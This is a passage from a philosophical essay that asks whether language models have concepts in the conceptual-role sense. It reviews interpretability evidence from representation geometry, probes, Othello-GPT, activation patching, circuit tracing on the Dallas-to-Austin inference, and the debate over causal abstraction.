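Hierarchical geometry in a network's representations doesn't show that the network draws the corresponding inferences. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives such a geometry from how often words appear near one another. It predicts the geometry for word2vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector based on its neighbors, and then finds the same geometry in large language models. Word2vec only stores a list of vectors and draws no inferences. If word2vec has the geometry too, the geometry can't show that a language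 model has learned conceptual roles and not just co-occurrence.

### Days on a circle

Some concepts don't fit on a line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in order around circles. A circle suits the days because Sunday comes just before Monday. If Monday is day 0, day k lies at

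```
(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))
```

and moving two days ahead is a turn of about 103 degrees, which takes Saturday to Monday. On a line, two days after Saturday would be a point beyond Sunday. The circles still lie in a plane within activation space, so they count against the claim that every property has a single direction, but not against linear subspaces in general.

Engels and colleagues also gave the models problems such as which day is two days from Monday:

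| Model | Days (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

Llama and Mistral used their circular representations of the days of the week, since moving a day around the circle changed their answers. GPT-2 had circles too, but its answers were no better than guessing. A researcher who looked only at the geometry would have credited all three models with the same grasp of the calendar. Part of the conceptual role of TUESDAY is the inference that two days later it is Thursday, and having the circle didn't enable GPT-2 to make that kind of inference reliably.

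### Colors, places and dates

Several experiments have compared the geometry of a network's representations with something outside language. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou and colleagues compared the distances between representations of color words in models trained only on text, such as BERT, with distances in CIELAB, a color space designed to match how different colors look to people. The two sets of distances corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colors than for cool ones. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023) found that the match held for common one-word color terms but weakened considerably for more subjective or abstract descriptions.

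Similarity is part of the conceptual role of a color concept. Someone with the concept ORANGE should judge that orange is more like red than like blue, and a good map of the colors contains that information. But the role also includes the inference from a surface's being orange all over to its not being red all over, and the distance between orange and red on the map doesn't express that inference.

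*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick 2022) tested whether a model could connect such a structure to a new domain. Patel and Pavlick wrote small grids as text, each with one marked cell, and gave the model a few examples with labels such as "left". They then tested it on directions that weren't in the examples, and did the same with color names and numerical color codes. The largest GPT-3 model could often extend the mapping, while much smaller models mostly failed. It could also extend the mapping when the whole space was rotated, so it wasn't just recalling which codes go with which names. Scrambling the space at random made the task much harder. This is better evidence than a probe provides, because the model itself had to make the connection. However, labeling a cell in a text grid is still very different from identifying a direction in physical space.

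The best-known maps found inside language models are of places and dates. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran tens of thousands of names through Llama 2 models and trained linear probes on the models' activations to predict a place's latitude and longitude, or the year a person died or a work was released. For places around the world, probes on the largest model accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in location. But a probe can do well by recognizing which country a place is in and predicting a point near that country's center. When Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries or states out of the training data, the probes became less accurate and tended to place the missing towns correctly relative to one another but in the wrong part of the map.

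These maps are part of the evidence for Søgaard's claim that models' representations share their structure with the world. But here too the researchers fit the map, and the network may not use it. A network with an accurate map of France would have part of the role of LYON if it used the map to work out that Lyon is nearer to Geneva than to Brest, but it might instead have stored that fact separately.

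### One structure or several

A concept has to recur in many thoughts, so the way a network organizes its concepts should stay much the same across tasks. Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Structure Coheres in Human Cognition but Not in Large Language Models*, tested this with behavior. They used several methods, such as listing a thing's properties or choosing which of two things is more like a third, to estimate how people and models organize familiar things. People's structures were similar across methods, languages and cultures. Each structure from a model resembled the human ones reasonably well, but a single model's structures varied much more across tasks than people's did.

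Later work found more stability inside larger models. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B descriptions paired with matching words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite" for the moon. The model supplied the right word 79.5 percent of the time after one example and 89.5 percent after 24. For each set of examples, the researchers also computed how similar the model's states for different descriptions were to one another. The pattern of similarities after one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the pattern after 120 examples, and this rose to 0.97 after 24.

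The similarities also matched human judgments better than those from older word vectors. On SimLex-999, a test of how alike people find two things rather than how strongly they associate them, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText's word vectors. In another test, people saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The model's similarities predicted their choices 52 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for FastText and 33 percent for guessing.

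Xu and colleagues' results are good evidence that many descriptions of the moon lead the network to similar states. They don't overturn Suresh and colleagues' finding, which concerned changes of task, because Xu and colleagues only varied the examples within one task. Models whose structure was closer to Llama's also tended to do better at understanding and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83, but larger models trained on more data might become more similar to Llama and perform better for separate reasons.

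A network's geometry may also separate words better than the categories they express. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple, compact region of activation space to examples of each concept and checked which new examples fell inside it. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the regions for human-labeled categories of meaning contained about 94 percent of the new examples that belonged there. But with equal numbers of members and nonmembers, only 57 percent of the examples inside a region were members, and 50 percent would mean no separation. For groups of occurrences of the same or related words, the figure was 79 percent. A linear probe might have separated the categories better, so this result counts against representing them as compact regions rather than against attributing the concept MAMMAL to the model.

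### Truth and negation

Truth probes show more directly how a probe can miss an inference. They are trained to find a direction that separates the activations of true sentences from those of false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained such probes on LLaMA 30B with ordinary statements of fact, then tested them on statements containing "not". A probe that tracks truth should classify a sentence and its negation as one true and one false, but accuracy on the negated sentences was often close to chance and sometimes below it.

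Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, later explained this failure. They found two relevant directions. One separates true from false in both kinds of sentence, while the other reverses when a sentence is negated. In a simplified version with scores of 1 and −1, a probe that adds the two scores gives these results:

| Sentence | General direction | Reversing direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
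| Whales are mammals | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Whales are fish | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Whales are not fish | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Whales are not mammals | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The two directions agree on the first two sentences, so a probe trained only on sentences like these can't learn which direction matters. If it gives more weight to the direction that reverses under negation, it classifies negated sentences backward. Training it on negated sentences as well fixes this. Levinstein and Herrmann's result therefore came from a failure of the probes and doesn't show that the network lacked a state for truth.

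Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to build the logic of negation into the probe itself. Their method uses no labels. It penalizes a probe unless it gives a sentence x⁺ and its negation x⁻ confident probabilities that add up to 1:

```
penalty = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²
```

A probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it has a penalty of zero, even though it ignores truth. Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to rule out that solution. Levinstein and Herrmann still found probes with low penalties and poor accuracy, and pointed out that properties other than truth can satisfy the same condition. The penalty also doesn't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsity, because swapping every 1 and 0 doesn't change the penalty. As with the AND gate, the problem is that one rule, here about negation, is too small a part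 of TRUE's role to pick out the concept.

### Activations in prose

Probes can find only what researchers think to look for. Another approach uses a language model to describe in ordinary English what goes on inside a network. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey methods in which a model uses the texts that most activate a neuron to write a description of it, such as "references to the 1980s". A second model then predicts the neuron's activity from the description. In the best-known early study, only about 1,000 of the descriptions for 307,200 GPT-2 XL neurons scored 0.8 or more out of 1.

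Natural language autoencoders, a more recent method, describe a whole activation. One network turns the activation into prose, and another reconstructs the activation from the prose alone. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the prose has preserved much of what was in the activation, including things no one had thought to probe for.

The network that writes the description also has information about whales, which makes it difficult to attribute conceptual roles to the network under study. Suppose an activation carries only the information that the text is about a whale, and the description reads "a large sea mammal that breathes air". The second network could rebuild the activation from this description, but the inference to MAMMAL might have happened in the network that wrote the description and not in the one under study. Cappelen and Dever's complaint about the label "dog snout"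 applies here too, except that now a machine supplies the label. A researcher could check by changing "mammal" to "fish" in the description, rebuilding the activation, putting it back into the original network and seeing what changes.

### Similar states, different conclusions

Most of these findings concern which states are alike, whereas a conceptual role concerns what follows from what. Similarity, like co-occurrence, is symmetric, and it doesn't express exclusion. The critique on LessWrong reports that the vectors for joy and sadness were roughly at right angles, not opposite as expected. Park estimated both vectors and found a cosine of 0.22, which makes them slightly similar. Yet someone who learns that a friend is overjoyed at some news will usually conclude that the friend isn't sad about it.

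Suppose a network represents HOT as (3, 1) and COLD as (3, −1), where the first number encodes that the text is about temperature and the second encodes which end of the scale it is about. The vectors are close, with a cosine of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. With this same geometry, HOT and COLD can have different roles depending on which numbers the later layers use. If a later layer uses the second number to work out whether a pan will burn someone, HOT and COLD lead to opposite conclusions. If the later layers use only the first number, HOT and COLD lead to the same conclusions, and the network hardly distinguishes them.

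The role can also stay the same while the geometry changes. The two networks that differed in the angle between a pair of words matched each other's next-word probabilities on every text. That example depends on the last step of the calculation being linear, and earlier layers allow less freedom. Still, it shows that an observer can't determine a role from angles alone, even with perfect measurements.

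Defenders of the geometric evidence could fairly reply that they don't rely on a single distance. HOT and COLD are close, but they differ along a direction that also separates BOILING from FREEZING, and a whole pattern of directions might capture a role that no single similarity does. Some recent work looks for patterns that could do this. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) tries to recover from the geometry which concepts fall under which, and how they combine. Roughly, it treats a concept as the region where certain attributes are high enough. The region for WHALE lies inside the region for MAMMAL because a whale has all the attributes of a mammal and some more. Containment could therefore represent the one-way inference from WHALE to MAMMAL, and two regions that don't overlap could represent exclusion.

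The geometry would also have to represent how concepts combine. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, observe that if an activation were just the sum of its concepts' vectors, the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 would have the same activation. By the same reasoning, so would "whales eat squid" and "squid eat whales", although only the first is a reason to think that squid are in danger. Zhang and McCoy propose that networks multiply each word's vector by a vector for its position, such as subject or object, before adding the results. For simple sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", this scheme accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation in the activations of three recent language models, including Qwen3 8B.

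Such a pattern is evidence of a role only if it extends to new cases. If a prompt introduces an invented animal, the velk, as a mammal, the state for "velk" should move into the region for MAMMAL, and states in later layers should then carry the information that velks produce milk. Word2vec could not do this, because its vectors are fixed before the prompt is written. The later layers must also depend on the state for "velk" being in that region. GPT-2 represented the days of the week in the right order but still couldn't count two days ahead, so a researcher has to change the pattern and see whether the network's conclusions change with it.

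## What causal interventions show

If conceptual roles are patterns of causes and effects, a state that researchers can read but that changes nothing later in the network plays no conceptual role. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. Researchers therefore change a network's activations during a run and observe the effects downstream.

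Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a small example of how much a feature's apparent meaning can differ from how the model uses it. Features are components that a second network picks out of a model's activations. Two features were active on the same token of the question "What is the color of grass?" Both responded to texts about green and raised the probability of words for green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from "green" to "red", while suppressing the other changed nothing. The second feature fed into later features for numerical color codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

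The two features had similar inputs but different effects, so a role theorist would count them as different states. The researchers then collected ten groups of similar-looking features and asked a Claude model to pick the one in each group that would change an answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and guessing gives about 0.5, the model scored 0.46 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature, and 0.38 when it also saw which later features each one fed into. Information about the features' consequences improved the model's predictions, but they were still much less reliable than running the experiment.

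### Patching, steering and ablation

Researchers mostly use three kinds of intervention:

- Ablation removes part of an activation, for example by setting a feature to zero, to see what the network can no longer do.
- Steering adds a direction to an activation, as in h′ = h + αd, where d is the direction and α sets the strength of the change.
- Patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. The copy can be the whole activation or only its component along some direction.

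Researchers also need a way to match a pattern of inference to a network before they can conclude from such edits that the network follows it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares this to studying the weather or an economy, where a few large-scale variables stand in for a huge number of small ones. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the algorithm's variables match parts of the network's activations, and changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

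For example, an algorithm for naming the capital of the state that contains a given city might have two steps:

```
STATE  = the state that contains the city
ANSWER = the capital of STATE
```

To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on a question about Dallas and another about Oakland, which is in California. They then copy the part of the activation that they have matched to STATE from the Oakland run into the Dallas run. In the algorithm, this swap turns Texas into California and the answer into Sacramento. If the network also answers "Sacramento", it agrees with the algorithm on this swap. In general, for a base input b, a source input s and a variable V that matches the part h_V of the activations, the test is whether:

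```
network(b, with h_V copied from s) = algorithm(b, with V copied from s)
```

The share of swaps that pass is the interchange intervention accuracy.

A short-arm conceptual role is also a pattern of states that lead to one another, so causal abstraction comes close to defining what it takes for a network to have one. But the algorithm has to contain the whole role, and the two steps above contain very little of the role of TEXAS, which also connects to cattle, oil and Mexico.

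### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game played on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. One move can change many squares, so it is hard to tell from a list of past moves which moves are legal next.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT network on 20 million lists of legal but otherwise random Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square a player can move to, and it was given neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before. It hadn't just memorized games, because a version trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening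 moves still made errors only 0.02 percent of the time.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes a thought experiment in which you are playing a board game while someone calls out legal moves. You discover that the caller has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches your board. You would naturally conclude that the calls depend on the seeds, and you could check by moving a seed and listening for a change in the calls.

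In a similar experiment, Li and colleagues first trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 percent, while probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network. They then adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified one disc as the opposite color. They repeated this in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise have restored the original color from earlier information.

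The researchers took the network's N most probable moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. They tried this on 1,000 boards that could occur in a game and 1,000 that no legal sequence of moves could produce.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found a simpler code in the same network. It represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached an accuracy of 99.6 percent, compared with 75 percent for black, white and empty. Nanda and colleagues could then edit the board by adding one direction to the activations at each layer. These were the average numbers of errors per board:

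| Edit | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc's color, possible boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: change a disc's color, impossible boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's color | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The impossible boards matter most, because the network can't have learned which moves suit them by seeing them in games. The experiments establish an input link, from the moves to the state of each square, and an output link, from those states to the next move. Millière and Buckner take the edits to confirm that the states have a causal role. The edits also show that a state can misrepresent the game and still affect the network's moves. After an edit, the network treats a disc as the opponent's when it was the player's own in the actual game, and it chooses moves that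 fit the error.

There is also something like an inferential link, because whether a move is legal depends on several squares together. But the network uses what it infers about the board only to predict legal moves. A person who knows that a corner square is black can also use that fact to count discs, describe the position or plan a trap. So these experiments show little reuse across contexts.

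The board doesn't fully explain the network's moves. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggested that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Even so, editing the board in 1,000 late positions left an average of only 0.11 errors per position, so the network was still using it. In 2024, researchers writing on the forum LessWrong concluded that the network works out the board from many local rules, each covering a few squares. Their best guess was that it has no single general procedure for doing so.

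Relying on a collection of local rules does not by itself rule out having a concept, since people also recognize whales by many separate signs, such as a spout or a tail. A role theorist asks whether the signs lead to a shared state that the thinker then uses. There would be no such state if each local rule led directly to a move, but the edits count against that, because changing the state of one square changed the moves in the right way. Local rules are a bigger problem for generality, since they may fail in positions that none of them covers.

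Othello-GPT is a tiny model trained only on Othello. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven larger or more varied language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They found that all seven learned the layout of the board and had very similar features for it. This extends the evidence from probing to more models, but not the evidence from editing.

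### The same concept in different languages

A concept should also be independent of the language that expresses it. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this by patching between translation prompts in Llama 2 7B. Each prompt gave five examples of translated words and then a new word to translate. In one run, for instance, the model had to translate the German word for BOOK into Italian. In another, it had to translate the French word for LEMON into Chinese. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs:

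| Layer of the copy | Most likely answer in the second run |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | LEMON in Chinese |
| 12–16 | LEMON in Italian |
| 17–31 | BOOK in Italian |

In the middle layers, the copied activation already specified the output language but not yet the concept, so the patch changed only the language. The researchers also changed the concept without changing the language. To do this, they copied activations from the token of the word itself, rather than from the end of the prompt, into the chosen layer and all later ones. When the chosen layer was 15 or earlier, the model gave the Chinese word for BOOK.

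These results still fit two explanations. The network might have one state for BOOK, or it might have separate states for the German and French words and know how to translate between them. To decide, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for a word across five input languages. If each activation is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language, the average is:

```
(1/5) Σ (z_BOOK + z_language) = z_BOOK + (1/5) Σ z_language
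```

Averaging across languages leaves the part for BOOK unchanged. The average made the right Chinese word more likely than a state from a single language did, while averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not. The researchers found the same pattern in six other models, including Llama 2 70B. If the network had a separate state for each language, averaging across languages should have produced a mixture that it couldn't use well.

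They also put the averaged state into a prompt that asked for a dictionary definition. The model's definitions were at least about as close to the reference definitions as when it received the word normally. States from translation prompts and definition prompts worked about equally well.

This is strong evidence of an input link, since words in many languages lead to interchangeable states. It is also evidence of reuse across languages and across two tasks. It is weaker evidence of inference. To translate "whale", a network only has to match one word to another, as a bilingual dictionary does. Writing a definition is closer to inference, because it involves saying what kind of thing a whale is. The network under study wrote the definitions itself, so no second network could have supplied the inference. But the network might have stored each definition as a unit, and nobody edited one part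 of a state to see whether the related conclusions changed.

Dumas and colleagues tested simple words that a picture could illustrate. They note that they left out words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", roughly the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. It is still an open question whether an English description of that feeling leads to the same state in the model as the German word.

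### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's experiment with state capitals tested an inference more directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model might have gone from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it might have memorized a connection between Dallas and Austin.

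Individual neurons in the model take part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers built a "replacement model", as the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* calls it. It imitates the original but replaces the neurons in the perceptron layers with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers traced which features strengthened which others and grouped the features by hand. The features for Dallas strengthened those for Texas. The features for Texas and for "capital" then both contributed to features that made the model output "Austin".

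The tracing only suggested a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it on that model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other states' capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the features for saying a capital but left the Texas group largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found in a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

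Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing an inferential link. The prompt mentions neither Texas nor Austin, and the model's internal state for Texas has to combine with its state for "capital" to produce the answer. The experiment also shows an input link from Dallas and an output link to the word "Austin". Replacing the internal state for Texas with the one for California changed the answer as one would expect from the content of the two concepts.

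There are three reasons to be cautious about this evidence. The model uses a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so the two-step inference explains only part of its answer. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they present are successes. In some of their edits, the method guarantees that certain features will respond as the tracing predicted, so they put most weight on changes in the model's answer.

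Later work suggests that the Dallas result holds for similar questions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested 100 of them, half with a state as the middle step and half with a country. An automated method found a group of features for the middle step in 97 of the questions. Suppressing these features made the right answer less likely, and doubling their strength made it more likely, even on questions that the model initially got wrong.

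*ADAG* (2026) gives more detailed numbers for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers steered a group of features labeled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" was 53 percent and that of "Oklahoma" was 22 percent. Steering a group related to naming capitals made the model answer "Texas" 93 percent of the time, as if it had stopped after the first step. Steering a group labeled "western state capitals" had almost no effect, even though the label sounded relevant, and the probability of "Austin" was still 97 percent.

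### Where the middle step matters

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced a simpler way to make such swaps, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens provides a direction for each word in the vocabulary at each layer. Moving an activation slightly in that direction makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to say the word now or later in the text.

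Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, used these directions to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. If t and c are directions of length 1 for "Texas" and "California", their swap changes an activation h to:

```
h′ = h − (h·t)t + s|h·t|c
```

The second term removes the part that reads as Texas, and the third adds s times as much of California. With s = 4, an activation with 3 units of Texas would lose them and gain 12 units of California.

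The word "Texas" was readable at two tokens, "Dallas" and the last token of the question. At the city's token, swapping the state's direction changed the answer to the new state's capital in 92 percent of 40 pairs. Swapping the country's direction in a matching set of questions about world cities succeeded in 98 percent. Random edits never worked. Swapping the city's direction, Dallas for Oakland, worked less often, in 65 percent of the American pairs. So the network seems to have relied more on the direction for Texas than on the direction for Dallas.

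At the last token, the same swap produced the new capital in at most 8 percent of American pairs and 22 percent of the others. On the Dallas question, it made the model say "California". The activations for Texas led to a conclusion about Texas at the earlier position, but only to a word at the last token. A researcher who only read the activations would have found the same concept in both positions.

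Readings can also make a step look absent when the model relies on it. In questions about world cities, swapping the country at the city's token nearly always changed the capital. Yet in 77 percent of these questions, the capital became readable at the last token no later than the country did, which suggested that the model was using a memorized shortcut. These figures cover only the questions the model answered correctly, 25 of 46 about American cities and 30 of 51 about other cities. In most of its mistakes, the model gave the intermediate answer, such as "Florida" as the capital for Tampa. It had evidently connected Tampa to Florida but failed to infer the capital from the state.

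A concept also has to serve many inferences, and a question about capitals tests only one. Gurnee and colleagues studied larger and more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. They report that the directions found by the lens connect to more of the network, both before and after them, than other directions do. When they suppressed these representations, a model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This suggests that the network has a small set of states that many processes can use, which is roughly what a role theorist would expect of concepts.

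Whether two networks share a mechanism is a separate question. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes several ways mechanisms in different networks might match, such as doing the same job, sitting in the same layer or connecting to the same kinds of component. Trott tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models trained from different random starting weights. The heads emerged at much the same point in training, but their positions in the network were less consistent. This need not be a problem for conceptual role semantics, because a state's role depends on what it does and what it connects to, not on its layer.

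### Edits that open a new route

An edit is evidence of a role only if its effect travels by a route that the network normally uses. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed how this can fail when researchers patch only one direction of an activation. Here is a simple network with the problem. It takes a number x, computes three internal numbers and outputs x again:

```
h      = (x, 0, x)
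output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x
```

The output normally depends on h₃. The first number, h₁, carries x, but nothing later uses it. The second, h₂, would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

Suppose researchers patch along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, from a run in which x is 5 into a run in which x is 1. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁, and the patch spreads this difference equally over h₁ and h₂. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. By the usual test, the patch succeeds perfectly. But the network never uses this direction to compute its output without the patch, which activates a pathway that is otherwise dormant.

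Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that this account of an illusion would also rule out some explanations that everyone should accept. They blamed the illusions found in real networks on how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. The small network still shows that such illusions are possible in principle.

A state's role includes what would happen in other circumstances, but only those in which the thinker meets new evidence or draws a new conclusion. The dormant route is not part of the role, because h₂ is 0 for every value of x. The edit is more like surgery that gives someone a new connection between two parts of the brain, which wouldn't show what they meant before the operation.

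Researchers can check for this by dropping the part of the direction that nothing later uses. In the example, that leaves only h₂, which is 0 in both runs, so patching it does nothing, whereas patching h₃ gives 5. They can also copy whole activations, which are at least states the network produces by itself. Zahedi and colleagues did this with the city's token and found that it changed the capital about as often as their swap did.

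The danger is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction makes a patch succeed, because the search will favor dormant routes if they work. Nanda and colleagues' Othello directions came from probes trained only to read the board, and the lens directions came from averages over ordinary text, so an accidental success is less likely in those two cases but still possible.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

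Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more general objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that if researchers may match an algorithm's variables to a network's activations in any way, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. In addition, every possible output must be produced by some activation in each layer, and the network must have enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

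A sufficiently complicated map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can carry out the algorithm itself. Suppose a network correctly answers whether various animals produce milk, and the algorithm first decides whether the animal is a mammal. Because the activation for "whale" differs from every other, the map can assign it the label "mammal". When researchers change that label to "not a mammal", the map can substitute any activation that makes the network answer "no". Every swap then succeeds, even if the network has only a list of animals that produce milk and no intermediate step.

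Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, for the order in which the names appeared. Using a powerful nonlinear map, they matched the algorithm almost perfectly to networks of every size, even when the weights were random. The match held on test sentences they hadn't used to fit the map. It also held, though less closely, for the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

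With linear maps, by contrast, accuracy in the largest model rose as the network learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But linear maps can find only what the network represents linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a strict limit on the map may miss real structure, a loose one makes the result uninformative, and nobody has a principled way to choose between them.

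This is an experimental version of Newman's objection that structure is easy to find if any relation counts. Role theorists usually answer it by counting only causal relations. But the map determines which change to the network counts as changing MAMMAL to FISH. If any map is allowed and the network already gives the right answers, causal structure is almost as easy to find as the kind Newman discussed.

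Some limits on the map would answer the objection, at least in part. One is that the map should compute no more than the network's next step could. Each layer begins by multiplying (suitably rescaled) activations by weights, so a later layer can use a direction in activation space immediately, but it would need much more calculation to extract what a deep nonlinear map extracts. This is a reason to prefer linear maps that doesn't assume all concepts are linear. It also makes Nanda and colleagues' result more important than it may seem. Li and colleagues' edits relied on a nonlinear probe, so a critic could suspect that the probe computed some of what was attributed to the network. Nanda and colleagues edited the board with a single direction, which largely removes that suspicion.

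The strength of this evidence also depends on how the same kind of map performs on networks that can't have the concept. If it succeeds just as readily on random weights, its success is very weak evidence that the trained network has the concept, just as a probe's accuracy is weak evidence if the probe can learn random labels equally well.

Researchers can also fix the map in advance and test it on inferences that weren't used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists. Such a map depends on complete information about the network and its inputs, and it may not work on new cases. Testing it on more sentences of the same type isn't enough, since the maps for random networks passed that test. But researchers could fit a map for MAMMAL using questions about milk, then apply it unchanged to questions about hair, body temperature and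 an invented animal. If the map merely picked out activations that lead to the right answers about milk, there would be no reason to expect it to work on these other questions.

The Gemma experiment does well by this standard because the directions for "Texas" and "California" came from general text and were not fitted to questions about capitals. It also shows that strict limits can make a test miss information the network uses. When Zahedi and colleagues used the lens to swap words in questions about opposites or French translations, they succeeded at most 7 percent of the time, although copying the whole activation worked in 80 to 88 percent of cases. The lens gave no usable direction for the information that the full activation carried. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a concept, while a successful swap is much stronger evidence that it has one if the researchers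 chose the direction before they knew which inference they would test.

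## Whether models' inferences are general and consistent enough

The experiments on Dallas and Texas followed one inference at a time, but a conceptual role is a pattern of many inferences. Millière and Buckner question whether next-token training produces such patterns. This training rewards a network for learning which words go together, and they find it unclear whether the resulting correlations amount to the inferential and causal roles that Block had in mind or merely simulate them. Part of this doubt is about norms, and the rest is about whether a network's inferences extend to new cases and agree with one another, which researchers can test.

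### Association and inference

A role theorist first has to say how inferring differs from associating. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2023) calls a step "content-specific" if it is reliable only because of its particular contents, and suggests that associations are content-specific. A network that goes straight from DOG to BARKS will usually be right, but only because dogs bark, and the step doesn't help it work out what to conclude about parrots. A non-content-specific step works in the same way whatever it is about. Someone who infers that Socrates is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal should also infer that Oleg is skittish if Oleg is a meerkat and all meerkats are skittish.

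Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, set a stricter standard. A "bare inferential transition" takes a thinker from one thought to another because of the thoughts' logical structure, by a rule that is built into the thinker's mind but that the thinker needn't be aware of. They add that inferences respond to evidence, while associations change only through conditioning. If you learned that bananas are really red and that you had been tricked, you would stop inferring that a thing is yellow because it is a banana. An association between bananas and yellow would fade only after you repeatedly encountered one without the other.

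They also cite an experiment that separates the two in people. Subjects read "If p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then saw p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice it. This made q easier to process, but flashing q did not make p easier to process. An association between p and q should have worked in both directions.

On this account, going from APPLES ARE RED to APPLES ARE COLORED is an inference only if the thinker also uses the thought that red things are colored. That is too strict for most conceptual role theorists. Much of the role of WHALE consists of steps like the one to MAMMAL. Shea thinks such steps may be wired directly into human concepts, and Brandom counts them as good inferences without a further premise. Shea's own view of concepts suits a role theorist better, since he thinks concepts are useful because the same representation takes part in both direct steps and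 general inferences. WHALE can lead straight to MAMMAL, and it can also be used in an argument about any subject. A network could therefore rely on many associations and still have the concept, provided that the same state also enters into general inferences.

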